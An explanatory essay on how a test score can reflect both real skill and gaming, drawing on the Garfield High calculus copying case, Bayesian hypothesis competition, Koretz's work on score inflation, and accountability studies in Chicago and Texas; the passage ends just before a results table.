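# Why genuine skill and metric gaming can both explain the same score

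## Why a score can be both earned and gamed

A test score records performance on a fixed set of tasks. Schools, universities, employers, and the companies that build and compare AI models use scores to judge much wider abilities. When a score has consequences, people look for ways to raise it. Others may then explain a high score either by skill or by some way around the need for skill, and they usually argue as though proving one explanation would disprove the other.

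In 1982, eighteen students at Garfield High School, in a poor and largely Latino part of Los Angeles, took the Advanced Placement (AP) calculus exam, a national test on which a 3 out of 5 earns college credit. In *The Escalante Equation*, the journalist Jay Mathews (1988) describes how their teacher, Jaime Escalante, had built up the class from five exam takers in 1979, with the doors open at seven, a quiz every morning and a test every Friday. That teaching is one possible explanation for the scores. Another is copying, which came under suspicion after a reader for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which marked the exam, noticed the same odd mistakes in two solutions to Question Six. ETS reviewed all eighteen papers and concluded that the answers to that question on twelve of them suggested copying. Those twelve papers and two others had multiple-choice answers that matched another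 paper's to a degree expected once in 100,000 cases. ETS challenged all fourteen scores.

Twelve of the fourteen students agreed to retake the exam that August after one weekend of revision. All twelve passed under heavy supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lessons for a lifetime*.

That looked like a win for the teaching story. In 1987, however, ten of the former students let Mathews see their original papers. Nine had started Question Six with the wrong formula and had gone on to make an identical error in substitution, one that did not follow from the lines above it. Two of the nine said that a classmate had passed round a suggested solution near the end of the exam, and that they and some others had copied it. One of the two later took this back and called it a joke. Four others denied any copying, and Escalante was certain that there had been none. The students had also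 given ETS an innocent explanation: Escalante accepted only his own methods, so their steps were bound to look alike. That accounts for similar steps, but hardly for nine copies of the same non sequitur. The likeliest reading is that several students copied one answer on an exam they were able to pass without copying. If so, both stories are true of the same scores. (The copied solution was also wrong, so it can't have gained them much.)

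### Skill, gaming and cheating

People use a calculus score to judge a student's ability in calculus, which is the target skill. They care about the test questions only as evidence of that skill. The test samples it in roughly the way an opinion poll samples voters.

*Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) illustrates this with a magazine editor who picks interns partly by vocabulary. Testing every word an applicant knows is impossible, so the editor tests 40 words of middling difficulty. Now suppose someone teaches every applicant those 40 words before the test. Nearly all of them score well. The words were well chosen and the applicants really do know them, but the editor learns almost nothing about the rest of their vocabularies.

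Suppose there are 10,000 words at that level of difficulty and an applicant knows half of them. Before the lesson, she would expect to score 20 out of 40. Afterwards she scores 40, which suggests that she knows all 10,000 words, but she has only gone from 5,000 to 5,020. Her score has doubled while her vocabulary has grown by 0.4 percent. This is score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the target skill. The transferable part of a score or gain also shows up on other tasks that call for the target skill, while the test-specific part shows up only on this test or tests built like it. The applicant's gain is almost entirely test-specific, although the 20 words she learned do add to her vocabulary.

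In ordinary speech, "gaming" implies both that a score rose without the skill and that somebody broke a rule. Only the first affects how well the score measures the skill. Gaming here means raising a score without a matching rise in the target skill, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Cheating means raising a score by breaking the rules of the test. The two often occur together. Education Week (1995) reported that a former member of the academic team at Steinmetz High School in Chicago admitted that the coach had given the team answers to part of a 1994 competition test. When officials asked the next year's team to retake its test, the team refused, and the principal later announced that those students had cheated too.

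Plenty of gaming breaks no rules. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) cites a preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test that advises students to remember the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples, because questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally need whole-number answers. A student can follow that advice and answer the question correctly without being able to solve a right triangle with sides of 4 and 6. Test takers also may not know that their scores are suspect. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Students With Disputed SAT Scores Will Retake Exam* reports that about 20 students at a California high school had to retake the SAT, the college admission test, or lose their scores, because a private tutor's study material might have contained live questions. ETS acknowledged that the students might have seen the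 questions "inadvertently".

Conversely, a rule can be broken with no sign that scores were inflated. The Los Angeles Times' *Advanced Placement Exams of 250 Students Scrapped* reports that ETS threw out the AP scores of about 250 students at Mira Costa High School after complaints about cheating and seating. ETS found irregularities in how the school had run the exams but no evidence of cheating, so the scores may have measured what they should have. Breaking a rule could even build real skill. A team that trained for more hours than its league permits would deserve disqualification, but its members would still be better at the subject.

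### Competing without excluding each other

If skill and gaming can occur together, it needs explaining why evidence for one seems to count against the other. The philosophers Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, supply the distinction. Two hypotheses exclude each other when they cannot both be true. They compete when accepting one makes the other less probable, given the evidence. In symbols, H and H′ compete over evidence E when

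Pr(H | H′ & E) < Pr(H | E).

Exclusion is the extreme case, in which the left-hand side is zero. Hypotheses can also compete to lesser degrees, either directly or only because they explain the same evidence. A detective who doubts that Smith and Jones committed a robbery together because they are sworn enemies is relying on direct competition. An asteroid strike and massive volcanic eruptions, by contrast, could each have killed the dinosaurs. Neither makes the other unlikely in itself, but a good case for the asteroid leaves less for the volcanoes to explain. Skill and gaming mostly compete in this second way. Some able students cheat and some weak ones don't, and the two hypotheses become rivals only when there is a high score that either could explain.

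Suppose that, before anyone sees the score, skill and gaming are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. The chance of a high score is 0.9 with both, 0.6 with only one and 0.1 with neither.

| Case | Chance of a high score | Probability before the score | Probability after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and gaming | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Skill only | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gaming only | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
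| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two values before it, divided by the overall probability of a high score, which is 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.55. "Both" is now the most likely of the four cases. The probability of skill, with or without gaming, has risen from 0.5 to 0.68, and so has the probability of gaming, with or without skill.

If we then learn that gaming took place, only the first and third rows remain possible, and the probability of skill falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60. The two hypotheses therefore compete, but the probability of skill is still above its initial 0.5. A high score is some evidence of skill here even when we know gaming was involved, because skill still makes a high score more likely among those who game.

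Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining ‘explaining away’*, write that confirming one cause of an event generally reduces the need to invoke the others, but that the reverse can happen. For independent causes, the direction depends on a condition that Schupbach and Glass take from Glass's earlier work. It compares two products. The first is the chance of the evidence under both causes times its chance under neither, and the second is the product of its chances under each cause alone. Here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is smaller than 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so confirming one cause makes the other less likely. On a harder test, skill alone or a trick alone might give only a 0.2 chance of a high score. If the other chances stay the same, the first product is still 0.09 but the second falls to 0.04, so confirming one cause makes the other more likely. The probability of skill is 0.79 given a high score, and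 it rises to 0.82 on learning of gaming, because the trick would rarely have worked without skill.

### Why exposure feels like refutation

A drop from 0.68 to 0.60 is small, but discovering gaming seldom feels like a small change, partly because people who admire a high score have usually assumed there was no gaming instead of averaging over the possibility. With the same numbers, the probability of skill given a high score and no gaming is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. For these people, the discovery lowers the probability from 0.86 to 0.60, and much of that drop corrects an assumption that the score alone didn't justify.

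The rest may come from treating the two stories as exclusive. People easily take "she earned it" to mean "skill and no gaming", and "she gamed it" to mean "gaming and no skill". Those two claims can't both be true, but they are only two rows of the table, and they leave out the most likely one. Asking for the main cause of the score has a similar effect, since there can be only one main cause. Schupbach and Glass object to this in the dinosaur debate because it replaces the hypotheses scientists are weighing with different ones that happen to be exclusive.

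They also simulated how much accuracy the shortcut loses. They drew random cases in which two hypotheses could both be true, then reasoned about each case as if the two were mutually exclusive. When the hypotheses were in some direct conflict, the shortcut identified the most probable one about 90 percent of the time or more. It was much worse at identifying every hypothesis that was probably true. At a direct conflict of 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1, it found fewer than three-quarters of the hypotheses that the correct calculation rated more likely than not, and it found an even smaller share when there was less conflict.

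Experiments suggest that people do reason this way, at least sometimes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth* describes work by the psychologist Toby Pilditch and colleagues. They told participants that a chemical test had a 94 percent chance of coming back positive if a suspect had handled explosives, and the same chance if she had handled playing cards, as she claimed. A positive result supports both claims. Participants recognised this on 40 percent of trials, and about as often answered that they couldn't tell. In those cases they treated support as a fixed quantity, so an even split left neither claim supported. The effect may be less robust than this suggests. *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision* reports one failed replication, with only 16 participants, and a second experiment,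 with 53, that found the effect. In other studies of explaining away, people sometimes make the opposite error, lowering the probability they give the rival cause by less than the arithmetic requires.

Exposed gaming should sometimes count for a great deal. If the method works equally well without skill, as a stolen answer key does, then everyone who has it has a 0.9 chance of a high score, and the probability of skill drops back to exactly 0.5. The score is then evidence of neither skill nor incompetence, and an honest verdict would be "unknown". The probability of skill falls below its starting point only if gaming is directly linked to lack of skill, for instance if people game mainly because they lack the skill. Suppose that one in five skilled test takers game, and four in five unskilled ones do. With the table's other numbers, the probability of skill is 0.57 after a high score and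 0.27 once the gaming is discovered. Whether such a link exists depends on the test and the people taking it, and an accuser who relies on it should argue for it. The Los Angeles Times carried a different account of Garfield, in which Mathews thought that fear had led some capable students to copy.

Accepting both stories has a price as well. "Skill and gaming" can never be more probable than "skill", because it says more and so has more ways of being wrong. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, notes the related oddity that a two-cause hypothesis seems to entail the one-cause hypothesis it competes with. Glass and Schupbach, in *Conjunctive Explanations*, ask when the longer explanation is nonetheless the better one. Their answer sets a gain against a cost. The gain is how much more probable the evidence becomes when the second cause joins the first. The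 cost is how surprising the second cause would be, given the first and the evidence. Adding h₂ to h₁ improves the explanation of e when

P(e | h₁ & h₂) / P(e | h₁) > 1 / P(h₂ | h₁ & e).

For the bare high score in the table, the left side is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 and the right side is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, so the condition fails. Someone who knows only that the score is high has no good reason to add gaming to an explanation from skill. (The threshold depends on how heavily one penalises extra claims, and Glass and Schupbach adopt a middling weight.) In the Garfield case, there is more to explain. Nine papers with the same illogical substitution are very improbable if skill is the only explanation, and anyone who has seen those papers will find copying unsurprising. Adding copying to skill therefore explains the evidence much better while making the explanation barely less probable, so the double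 explanation is preferable.

### How the two coexist

Skill and gaming can produce the same score because preparing for a known test often teaches something real. Koretz sorts test preparation into seven kinds. Working more effectively, teaching more and working harder should all produce real gains, within limits, and cheating is plainly bad. The other three are reallocation (moving time towards what the test covers), alignment (which he considers a form of reallocation) and coaching on details of the test. Each can produce real gains, inflation or both. A class that drops statistics to practise equations gets better at equations, and its score misleads only to the extent that it was also meant to reflect statistics. Coaching can make a score overstate how well students know even the tested material. Someone who finds x by eliminating wrong options knows less algebra than the answer implies.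 Yet a little coaching can make a score more accurate, as when young children first learn how to fill in an answer sheet. The psychometrician Samuel Messick divided such outcomes into three kinds.

Exploits can also take ability. An exploit is a flaw in a test or its scoring that lets someone score without doing the task as intended, or the use of such a flaw. Somebody had to study years of geometry questions to notice that the same triangles kept appearing. Noticing this takes mathematical sense, though not quite the kind the examiners meant to test. The students who memorise the result need much less of it.

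Most scores are sums, so a student can copy one answer on a calculus paper and work out the rest. The two Garfield students who admitted copying said they had done so only on Question Six. The score as a whole is then neither simply earned nor simply gamed, although each answer may be one or the other.

### The second test

Since both can be present, the basic check is how much of a gain carries over to a second test of the same skill that nobody had reason to prepare for. If a school's average rises by 10 points on the test that counts and by 4 on a second test with the same scale, the simplest reading is that about 4 points are transferable and 6 are test-specific. Koretz, interviewed by Eduwonkette (2008) in *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, explains that scores can be inflated only if the test is predictable, since nobody can prepare narrowly for it without knowing something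 about what will be on it. Real gains still appear when students face what he calls, borrowing from Audrey Qualls, "unfamiliar particulars".

A second test can also help settle individual cases. The student whose gaming was exposed still had a 0.60 probability of being skilled. Suppose she then takes a test that can't be gamed, which 80 percent of skilled people and 20 percent of unskilled people pass. Passing would raise that probability to 0.86, and failing would lower it to 0.27. Failing would come much closer to refuting her skill than the exposure did.

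The Garfield retest only partly met this standard. It showed that those twelve students had not passed by copying. But they had spent a year and then an extra weekend preparing for that exam and its format, so the retest could not show how they would have done on unfamiliar kinds of calculus problems. A supervised retest checks for cheating, but detecting scores inflated within the rules requires a test that differs from the first in everything except the skill it measures.

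Such tests are hard to find. American researchers most often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a broad federal survey of achievement that schools rarely prepare for, but it covers only three grades and not every year. Koretz and Béguin add that the second test may cover somewhat different material, report on a different scale, or leave out different students. Students may also not try on a test they know has no consequences, which would make real learning look like inflation. This matters less when researchers compare trends than when they compare scores from a single year.

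Koretz and Béguin therefore propose hiding the second test inside the first. Some of the added questions would cover relevant content that the regular questions always skip, and others would present familiar content in an unfamiliar style. If students improve on the regular questions but not on the added ones, that suggests score inflation. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier work had documented inflation. Many of the comparisons gave the expected results, even though the design was biased against finding an effect.

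## Chicago, 1996 to 2000: test gains concentrated in some skills

In the mid-1990s, Chicago's elementary schools gave two standardised tests. The city's programme used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial multiple-choice test, and the state had its own exam, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program. In the 1996–97 school year, the district attached serious consequences to the Iowa test but none to the state exam. Researchers could therefore use the state exam as a rough check on the Iowa results, and they had several years of scores from before the change.

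Students in grades three, six and eight now had to reach a minimum score in both reading and mathematics to move up a grade. Those who fell short in May went to summer school for six weeks and tried again in August. In 1997 nearly half of the third graders subject to the rule fell short on the first try. The district eventually held back about 20 percent of third graders and 10 to 15 percent of sixth and eighth graders. It also put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students reached the national norm in reading, and it could dismiss or reassign the staff if scores did not improve. It put 71 elementary schools on probation in the first year.

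### Did the policy raise scores?

Scores on the Iowa test rose sharply, but they might have risen anyway. Middle-class families could have been returning to the city, or earlier reforms could have been starting to take effect. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002), the economist Brian Jacob looked for a break in the trend. He used the classes of 1993 to 1996 to estimate how scores depended on students' backgrounds, their earlier results and the existing trend, and then predicted how later classes would have scored without the policy. He included only students who were in their grade for the first time, because the district was now holding back many of the weakest.

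By 2000, students were scoring about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 above it in reading. The mathematics gain would move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 62nd percentile. *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob's shorter account of the study in Education Next, puts that gain at about a quarter of the usual difference between consecutive grades.

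A national or regional improvement could also have produced the break, so Jacob compared Chicago with Cincinnati, Gary, Indianapolis, Milwaukee and St. Louis, which had no similar policy. Their scores tracked Chicago's until 1996, then stayed roughly flat while Chicago's rose.

Some schools gamed the policy by changing whose scores counted. By 1998, special education placements had risen by 14 to 24 percent, depending on the grade, and the district left many of those students out of its reported results. Excluding weak students raises the average without anyone learning more, but it can't explain much of the gain. When Jacob put the missing students back and assumed that those who hadn't taken the test would have scored near the bottom of their schools, his estimate for eighth-grade mathematics in 1998 went from 0.31 to 0.32. The district also rotated several versions of the Iowa test, and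 comparing only the years that used the same version cut that estimate to between 0.22 and 0.25, which is still a large effect.

### The state exam did not jump

State exam scores show no matching break in trend for grades three and six. In 1993 Chicago was 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations behind other urban districts in Illinois. The gap narrowed over the next few years, but in those two grades the narrowing began before the policy and did not speed up in 1997. Eighth graders' scores did show some break, mainly in reading.

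How much this counts against the Iowa gains depends on the baseline. Chicago improved about equally on both tests over the decade as a whole, which suggests that the gains were largely transferable. Relative to earlier trends, however, the policy had a large effect on Iowa scores and little or none on the state exam, which suggests inflation. When Jacob adjusted only for changes in students and schools, Chicago gained on the other urban districts in all three grades and both subjects. When he also assumed that each district's earlier trend would have continued, five of those six estimates turned negative.

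That assumption is open to some doubt. Before 1996, the state exam was the one schools worried about. Newspapers compared schools by its results, and in 1995 the state began using them to put weak schools on a watch list. Chicago's early progress on the state exam may therefore be partly due to preparation for it, which would have been hard to keep up once attention moved to the Iowa test. For part of this period, then, the state exam was more like the first test than the second.

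The two tests also differed in content. The Iowa test had more plain computation, while the state exam often put its arithmetic inside word problems. In reading, the state exam used fewer and longer passages, and a question could have several correct answers. Jacob could not estimate how Chicago would have done on a state exam with the Iowa test's mix of questions, because the state did not provide results for individual questions.

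Students may also have tried harder on the Iowa test and stopped caring about the state exam. According to Education Next, Jacob concluded that it is extremely difficult to know what to expect even in the best case.

State-exam scores fell furthest below their trend in the schools that had been doing best on the Iowa test, by about 0.13 standard deviations in each subject. The weakest schools showed no significant change. This counts against the simplest account of score inflation, because if narrow preparation for the Iowa test had caused the shortfall, one would expect it to be greatest in the weakest schools, where the threat of probation was greatest.

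### Which questions improved

Jacob then compared question types within the Iowa test. The share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts, such as place value, and by 6.8 points on computation. It rose by about 5.5 points on data interpretation and estimation, and by only 4.3 points on problem-solving.

Jacob's full paper shows a sharper contrast by comparing results on identical questions, which was possible because the district used the same version of the test in 1994, 1996 and 1998. After adjusting for each question's difficulty and position in the test, correct answers rose by 3.9 points on basic skills (number concepts and computation) and by 1.7 points on the rest. The difference between the two gains is statistically significant, but the 1.7-point gain on its own is not. Students improved by 5.7 points at computing with fractions and hardly at all at choosing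 a strategy for a word problem.

This is roughly what one would expect if teachers concentrated on skills that were common on the test and easy to teach. Surveys of Chicago teachers also found more preparation for the Iowa test after 1996. Every group of schools improved most on the basic skills, but the low-achieving schools also improved in problem-solving and data analysis, where higher-achieving schools made little or no progress. Arithmetic drills in low-achieving schools therefore do not fully explain the pattern.

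Guessing explains little of the rise in scores. The test had no penalty for wrong answers, yet only 58 percent of eighth graders answered every mathematics question in 1994, rising to nearly 63 percent by 1998. Across the test, the share of questions attempted rose by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, while the share of attempted questions answered correctly rose by 4 to 5 points. Even if every additional answer was a random guess, guessing would account for only 10 to 15 percent of the gains. In separate work, Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt found that cheating by teachers increased substantially under the policy, but they estimated that it explained only an extremely small part of the rise.

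Reading scores, by contrast, rose by roughly 5 points on every type of question, but much more towards the end of the test. Students improved by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 points on the last fifth. Jacob attributes this to stamina. Mathematics scores showed no such pattern, probably because that test came in short sections.

Effort is hard to classify. A student who used to give up halfway through the test and now finishes it may score higher without reading any better. The gain is then score inflation, yet the new score is more accurate because the old one was too low.

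### How a real gain can still be inflated

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) offers a way to think about uneven gains like these. Its framework is the source of the classes of test preparation described earlier, which range from more effective teaching through reallocation and coaching to cheating. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) explains the idea behind the framework. Many things affect a test score, including skills such as computation and incidental features such as question format. Each has a test weight, which is how strongly the score responds to it, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw.

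The two sets of weights seldom match. A short test has to give many important skills a weight of zero, and question format can affect scores even though nobody wants to measure students' skill with a particular format.

In these terms, reallocation shifts teaching towards skills with high test weights, as Chicago's mathematics results can illustrate. The gains in this table come from Jacob, but both sets of weights are invented. The second set reflects the skills an employer or a high school might care about.

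| Skill | Gain in points | Test weight (invented) | User's weight (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number concepts | 7.1 | 35% | 15% |
| Computation | 6.8 | 35% | 15% |
| Data interpretation and estimation | 5.5 | 15% | 30% |
| Problem-solving | 4.3 | 15% | 40% |
| Weighted gain | | 6.34 | 5.46 |

The score rises by 6.34 points, but the mix of skills that this user cares about improves by only 5.46. The other 0.88 points, or 14 percent of the gain, are inflation. In symbols, if skill i improves by gᵢ and has test weight tᵢ and user's weight uᵢ, then

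inflation = Σ (tᵢ − uᵢ) gᵢ.

A score gain can therefore be 86 percent real and still be inflated, even though nobody has cheated or learned a trick. But for someone who cares only about number concepts and computation, in equal parts, the relevant gain is 6.95 points, and the score understates it. In reading, every type of question improved by about 5 points, so changing their weights would make almost no difference.

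The example is generous to Chicago in three ways.

- It leaves out anything the test didn't cover. If the user puts a fifth of the weight on untested topics in which students gained nothing, the relevant gain drops to 4.36 points and the inflated share rises to 31 percent.
- It assumes that every gain on the questions reflects a gain in the skill. If 2 of the 7.1 points on number concepts came from coaching, the inflated share would be 19 percent instead of 14.
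- It uses the raw gains. With the adjusted estimates of 3.9 points for basic skills and 1.7 for the rest, the excess is again 0.88 points, but the whole gain is now only 3.24 points, so the share is 27 percent.

### Is a narrow gain worth having?

The abstract of Jacob's full paper attributes the gains largely to "test-specific skills and student effort", but in Education Next he says that they may well reflect authentic learning in certain areas. The two descriptions are compatible because the "test-specific skills" are those that the Iowa test emphasised, and they include computing with fractions, which is also useful outside the test.

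Jacob was partly arguing with Koretz, who had written that better mastery of the sampled questions is "of no interest" unless it supports the conclusion that students know more of the whole subject. Jacob asked whether this meant that learning to add fractions was of no interest. He proposed asking whether a gain is meaningful, that is, whether it comes from greater understanding and matters educationally, even if it doesn't carry over to other exams. Gains from cheating are not meaningful in this sense. Gains from trying harder on the day may not be either, although Jacob allows that learning to try hard at critical moments has some value.

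Teaching valuable material is better than wasting time, but a school can do that and still neglect other material that users of the scores assume its students know. Koretz told *Education Week* about a principal who saw no harm in teaching to the state's test because it measured important things, reasoning that Koretz called nonsense. For the same reason, aligning tests more closely with the curriculum is not a sufficient remedy, as Koretz argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005).

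Kentucky is his best example, and it avoids some of Chicago's difficulties. State law required Kentucky's tests to reflect the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, so the national assessment made a good second test. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on the national one. After three years, mathematics gains were roughly four times as large on the state test. (Texas had a similar gap.)

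Jacob and Koretz are partly answering different questions. Koretz asks what a parent or an official can conclude from a score, while Jacob asks whether the children gained anything worthwhile. An official could easily conclude less than hoped from Chicago's arithmetic gains, even if those gains were good for the children. Koretz does not deny that testing can have good effects. In Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, he says he weighed the good effects against the bad and concluded that the policy had failed on balance.

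The real disagreement could be about whether students learned fractions at the expense of something more important. If they did, even a meaningful gain might not have been worthwhile. The evidence from Chicago is fairly reassuring. State-exam scores kept rising in absolute terms. Science and social studies scores, which had no consequences attached, also rose, although the gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times larger. Students may have learned less in other areas than they otherwise would have, but there is no sign that they got worse.

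Jacob's own standard may be the harder one to meet. It requires understanding, and more correct answers on computation questions do not establish that.

### When the questions are predictable

When teachers can predict a test question, students need less understanding to answer it correctly. New York once expected seventh graders to compare numbers in scientific notation. Koretz reports that the state's tests had five questions on this topic in their first four years, and four of them asked students to pick the largest of four numbers written with powers of ten. A student who didn't know what an exponent is could be taught to choose the one with the largest raised number and, if two were tied, the one with the larger number in front.

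Whole topics were predictable too. New York tested one eighth-grade algebra standard six times in four years and another not at all. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013) found that over three years the state's eighth-grade mathematics tests covered 58 percent of the standards they were meant to represent, compared with 90 percent in Massachusetts.

If teachers respond to such patterns, students should improve most on the content that is tested most often. Jennings and Bearak (2014), whose work Koretz cites, found larger gains on material that had carried a high weight in earlier years. This supports the view that Chicago's results were a response to the test's contents. It doesn't show whether students learned the frequently tested topics or only how to answer the questions that recur. Both can happen, since students can also learn a topic by working through old questions.

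Test makers repeat similar questions because adapting an old question is cheaper than inventing a new one, and because teachers and parents protest when an important test surprises them. Similar questions also make scores easier to compare from year to year. In Chicago, Jacob could make his cleanest comparison because the district used the same version of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998. But by 1998 the district had already given those questions twice, and any teacher who remembered them had an advantage that Jacob's analysis could not remove.

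### Stakes or lax security?

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, thinks that lax test security inflates scores whatever the stakes, and that researchers have been wrong to blame high stakes. In 1987 a West Virginia doctor, John Jacob Cannell, reported that every state was claiming above-average results on nationally normed tests. Many people took this as evidence that high stakes inflate scores, but Phelps points out that nearly all of those tests had no formal consequences. Schools often gave them under loose supervision, sometimes after teachers had seen the questions. South Carolina, for instance, guarded its graduation exam closely but let teachers look at the commercial test on which its students did suspiciously well.

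Phelps's objection exposes a weakness in the word "stakes". If bad publicity is enough to make a test high-stakes, then almost every statewide test qualifies, and stakes can't explain why some scores are more inflated than others. His own numbers are weak, though. He estimated inflation from how far a state's students scored above the national median, after adjusting for their results on the national assessment. The average was 10.6 points in states with lax security, 9.7 with moderate security and 8.9 with tight security, across only 23 states. In a regression on 20 states, the link with security disappeared, and high stakes were associated with less inflation, though not at the usual level of significance. Phelps concedes that the regression is a poor test of the security hypothesis, because states with several tests could choose which one's precautions to describe.

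Phelps also criticises the study that first documented inflation experimentally, which Koretz and three colleagues presented in 1991. A school district had switched from one commercial test to another in 1987. Four years after students had last taken the old test for the district, the researchers gave it to a sample of third graders. They found that mathematics scores on the new test were inflated by half an academic year. Phelps fairly complains that the researchers never named the district or the tests, which makes the result impossible to replicate. He also asks why two different tests should agree, when teachers may well have been teaching different content by then. But if teachers had changed what they taught to suit the new test, that was reallocation, one of the things the researchers were trying to detect.

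Better security would not have prevented that or much else that inflates scores. New York published all its questions after using them, so teachers could study the patterns without seeing a live test. In Chicago, cheating explained very little of the gain.

The two explanations are also easier to combine than Phelps allows. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile review of a later book by Koretz in Nonpartisan Education Review, Phelps accepts that score inflation is real and common. He also attributes the manipulation of the 1980s to administrators who wanted to advertise good results, which is a form of pressure even if no law imposed it. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* lists both accountability pressure and badly run testing as possible causes of manipulated scores.

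Pressure gives people a reason to inflate scores, and lax security makes it easy. Sealing the booklets would stop a teacher from copying out this year's questions, but a teacher who has noticed what comes up every year could still inflate scores by teaching to it.

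## Texas high schools: exam pressure, college and earnings

Texas began rating its public schools by test results in 1993, three years before Chicago attached consequences to the Iowa test. Scores then rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". The share of students who passed the state's tenth-grade mathematics exam rose from 57 percent among those who started ninth grade in 1994 to 78 percent among those who started in 2000. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) reports these figures and examines what became of the students, which the Chicago research left open. The researchers found that pressure on schools raised college attendance and earnings for some students and lowered them for others.

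### The state test and the national assessment

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial group. On the national assessment, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country.

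Mathematics was more encouraging, at least in fourth grade. Scores there rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national assessment between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the country as a whole, though the gains on the state test were still much larger. Eighth graders barely outpaced the nation on the national assessment while making huge gains on the state's. (The mathematics comparisons are rougher, because the state figures cover 1994 to 1998.)

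The two tests also showed different racial gaps. On the national assessment, black fourth graders were a standard deviation behind white ones in reading in 1998, slightly further than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk substantially. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since some students were getting nearly every question right and had little room to improve.

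Klein and colleagues published their paper two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which Texas governor George W. Bush was a candidate. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* says the paper seemed to contradict another report from the same research organisation, which had celebrated Texas's gains on the national assessment. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because Texas students could be doing well compared with similar students elsewhere while the state's own test exaggerated how much they had improved.

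Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 schools three other tests a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of the three usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. Oddly, a school's average on the state mathematics test had almost no correlation with its average on the separate mathematics test (0.02), even though the correlation for individual students was 0.46. Schools with more poor students did worse on the other tests, as they usually do, but not on the state mathematics test. This could happen if schools with many poor students had prepared hardest for the state test. The researchers were reluctant to conclude much from 20 schools that did not represent the state.

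Preparing for the Texas exam would have been easy, because the state released the questions afterward and the next year's were much the same. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared the Texas and national tests question by question to see why their trends differed. The national test's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers did not explain the difference. Differences in the skills and formats tested accounted for the larger gains on the state test in fourth grade, much as the mix of questions mattered in Chicago, but not in eighth grade, so some of the Texas gap remains unexplained.

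### How Texas put pressure on a school

The state gave each school one of four ratings: Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary. A school's weakest result decided its rating. Texas calculated pass rates in reading, writing and mathematics for the whole school, and separately for white, African American, Hispanic and poor students if the group made up at least a tenth of the school. Attendance and dropout rates counted too, but in more than 90 percent of cases the weakest result was in mathematics.

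To be rated Acceptable in 1995, a high school needed at least 25 percent of each group to pass. That threshold rose five points a year, reaching 50 percent in 2000. The threshold for Recognized was 70 percent at first and 80 percent from 1998. Newspapers printed the ratings across full pages. A Low-Performing school had to undergo an evaluation that could lead to dismissals or closure.

Deming and colleagues based their comparison on the rising thresholds. A school where 37 percent of the weakest group typically passes would meet the threshold in 1996 but miss it by 1998, even if its students were no different. Students who entered the same school a few years apart could therefore face very different amounts of pressure.

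To identify the cohorts at risk, the researchers estimated each student's chance of passing from background and eighth-grade scores. They averaged these chances to predict a pass rate for each group in a school, with a margin of error. Suppose the prediction is 35 percent, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The group then has an even chance of meeting the 1997 threshold of 35 percent, but only a slim chance of meeting the 1998 threshold of 40 percent.

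Since every group has to pass, they multiplied the groups' chances together. In their example, one group is certain to reach the threshold and the other three have chances of 81.2, 95.3 and 88.7 percent, so the school has a 69 percent chance of at least an Acceptable rating. (The paper prints 0.766, which looks like a slip.) The groups overlap, since a poor Hispanic student belongs to two of them, but multiplying assumes that their results are independent, so the method probably overstates the risk. This matters less because the main analysis uses only whether a cohort faced any appreciable risk.

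That analysis used a single prediction for all of a school's cohorts, so only the thresholds changed from year to year. The researchers compared at-risk and safe cohorts within the same school, adjusting for students' backgrounds, earlier scores and statewide changes. They followed 887,713 students who first entered ninth grade between 1995 and 1999, using state records of exams, courses, college enrolment and wages. They counted all students under the first high school they attended, so a school could not look better in the study by pushing weak students out.

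### Exam results, college and pay

The table shows the estimated effects of the two kinds of pressure. "Low scorers" are students who had failed an eighth-grade exam. Estimates in brackets are not statistically significant. Earnings are for one year at about age 25, and the estimates include students who earned nothing.

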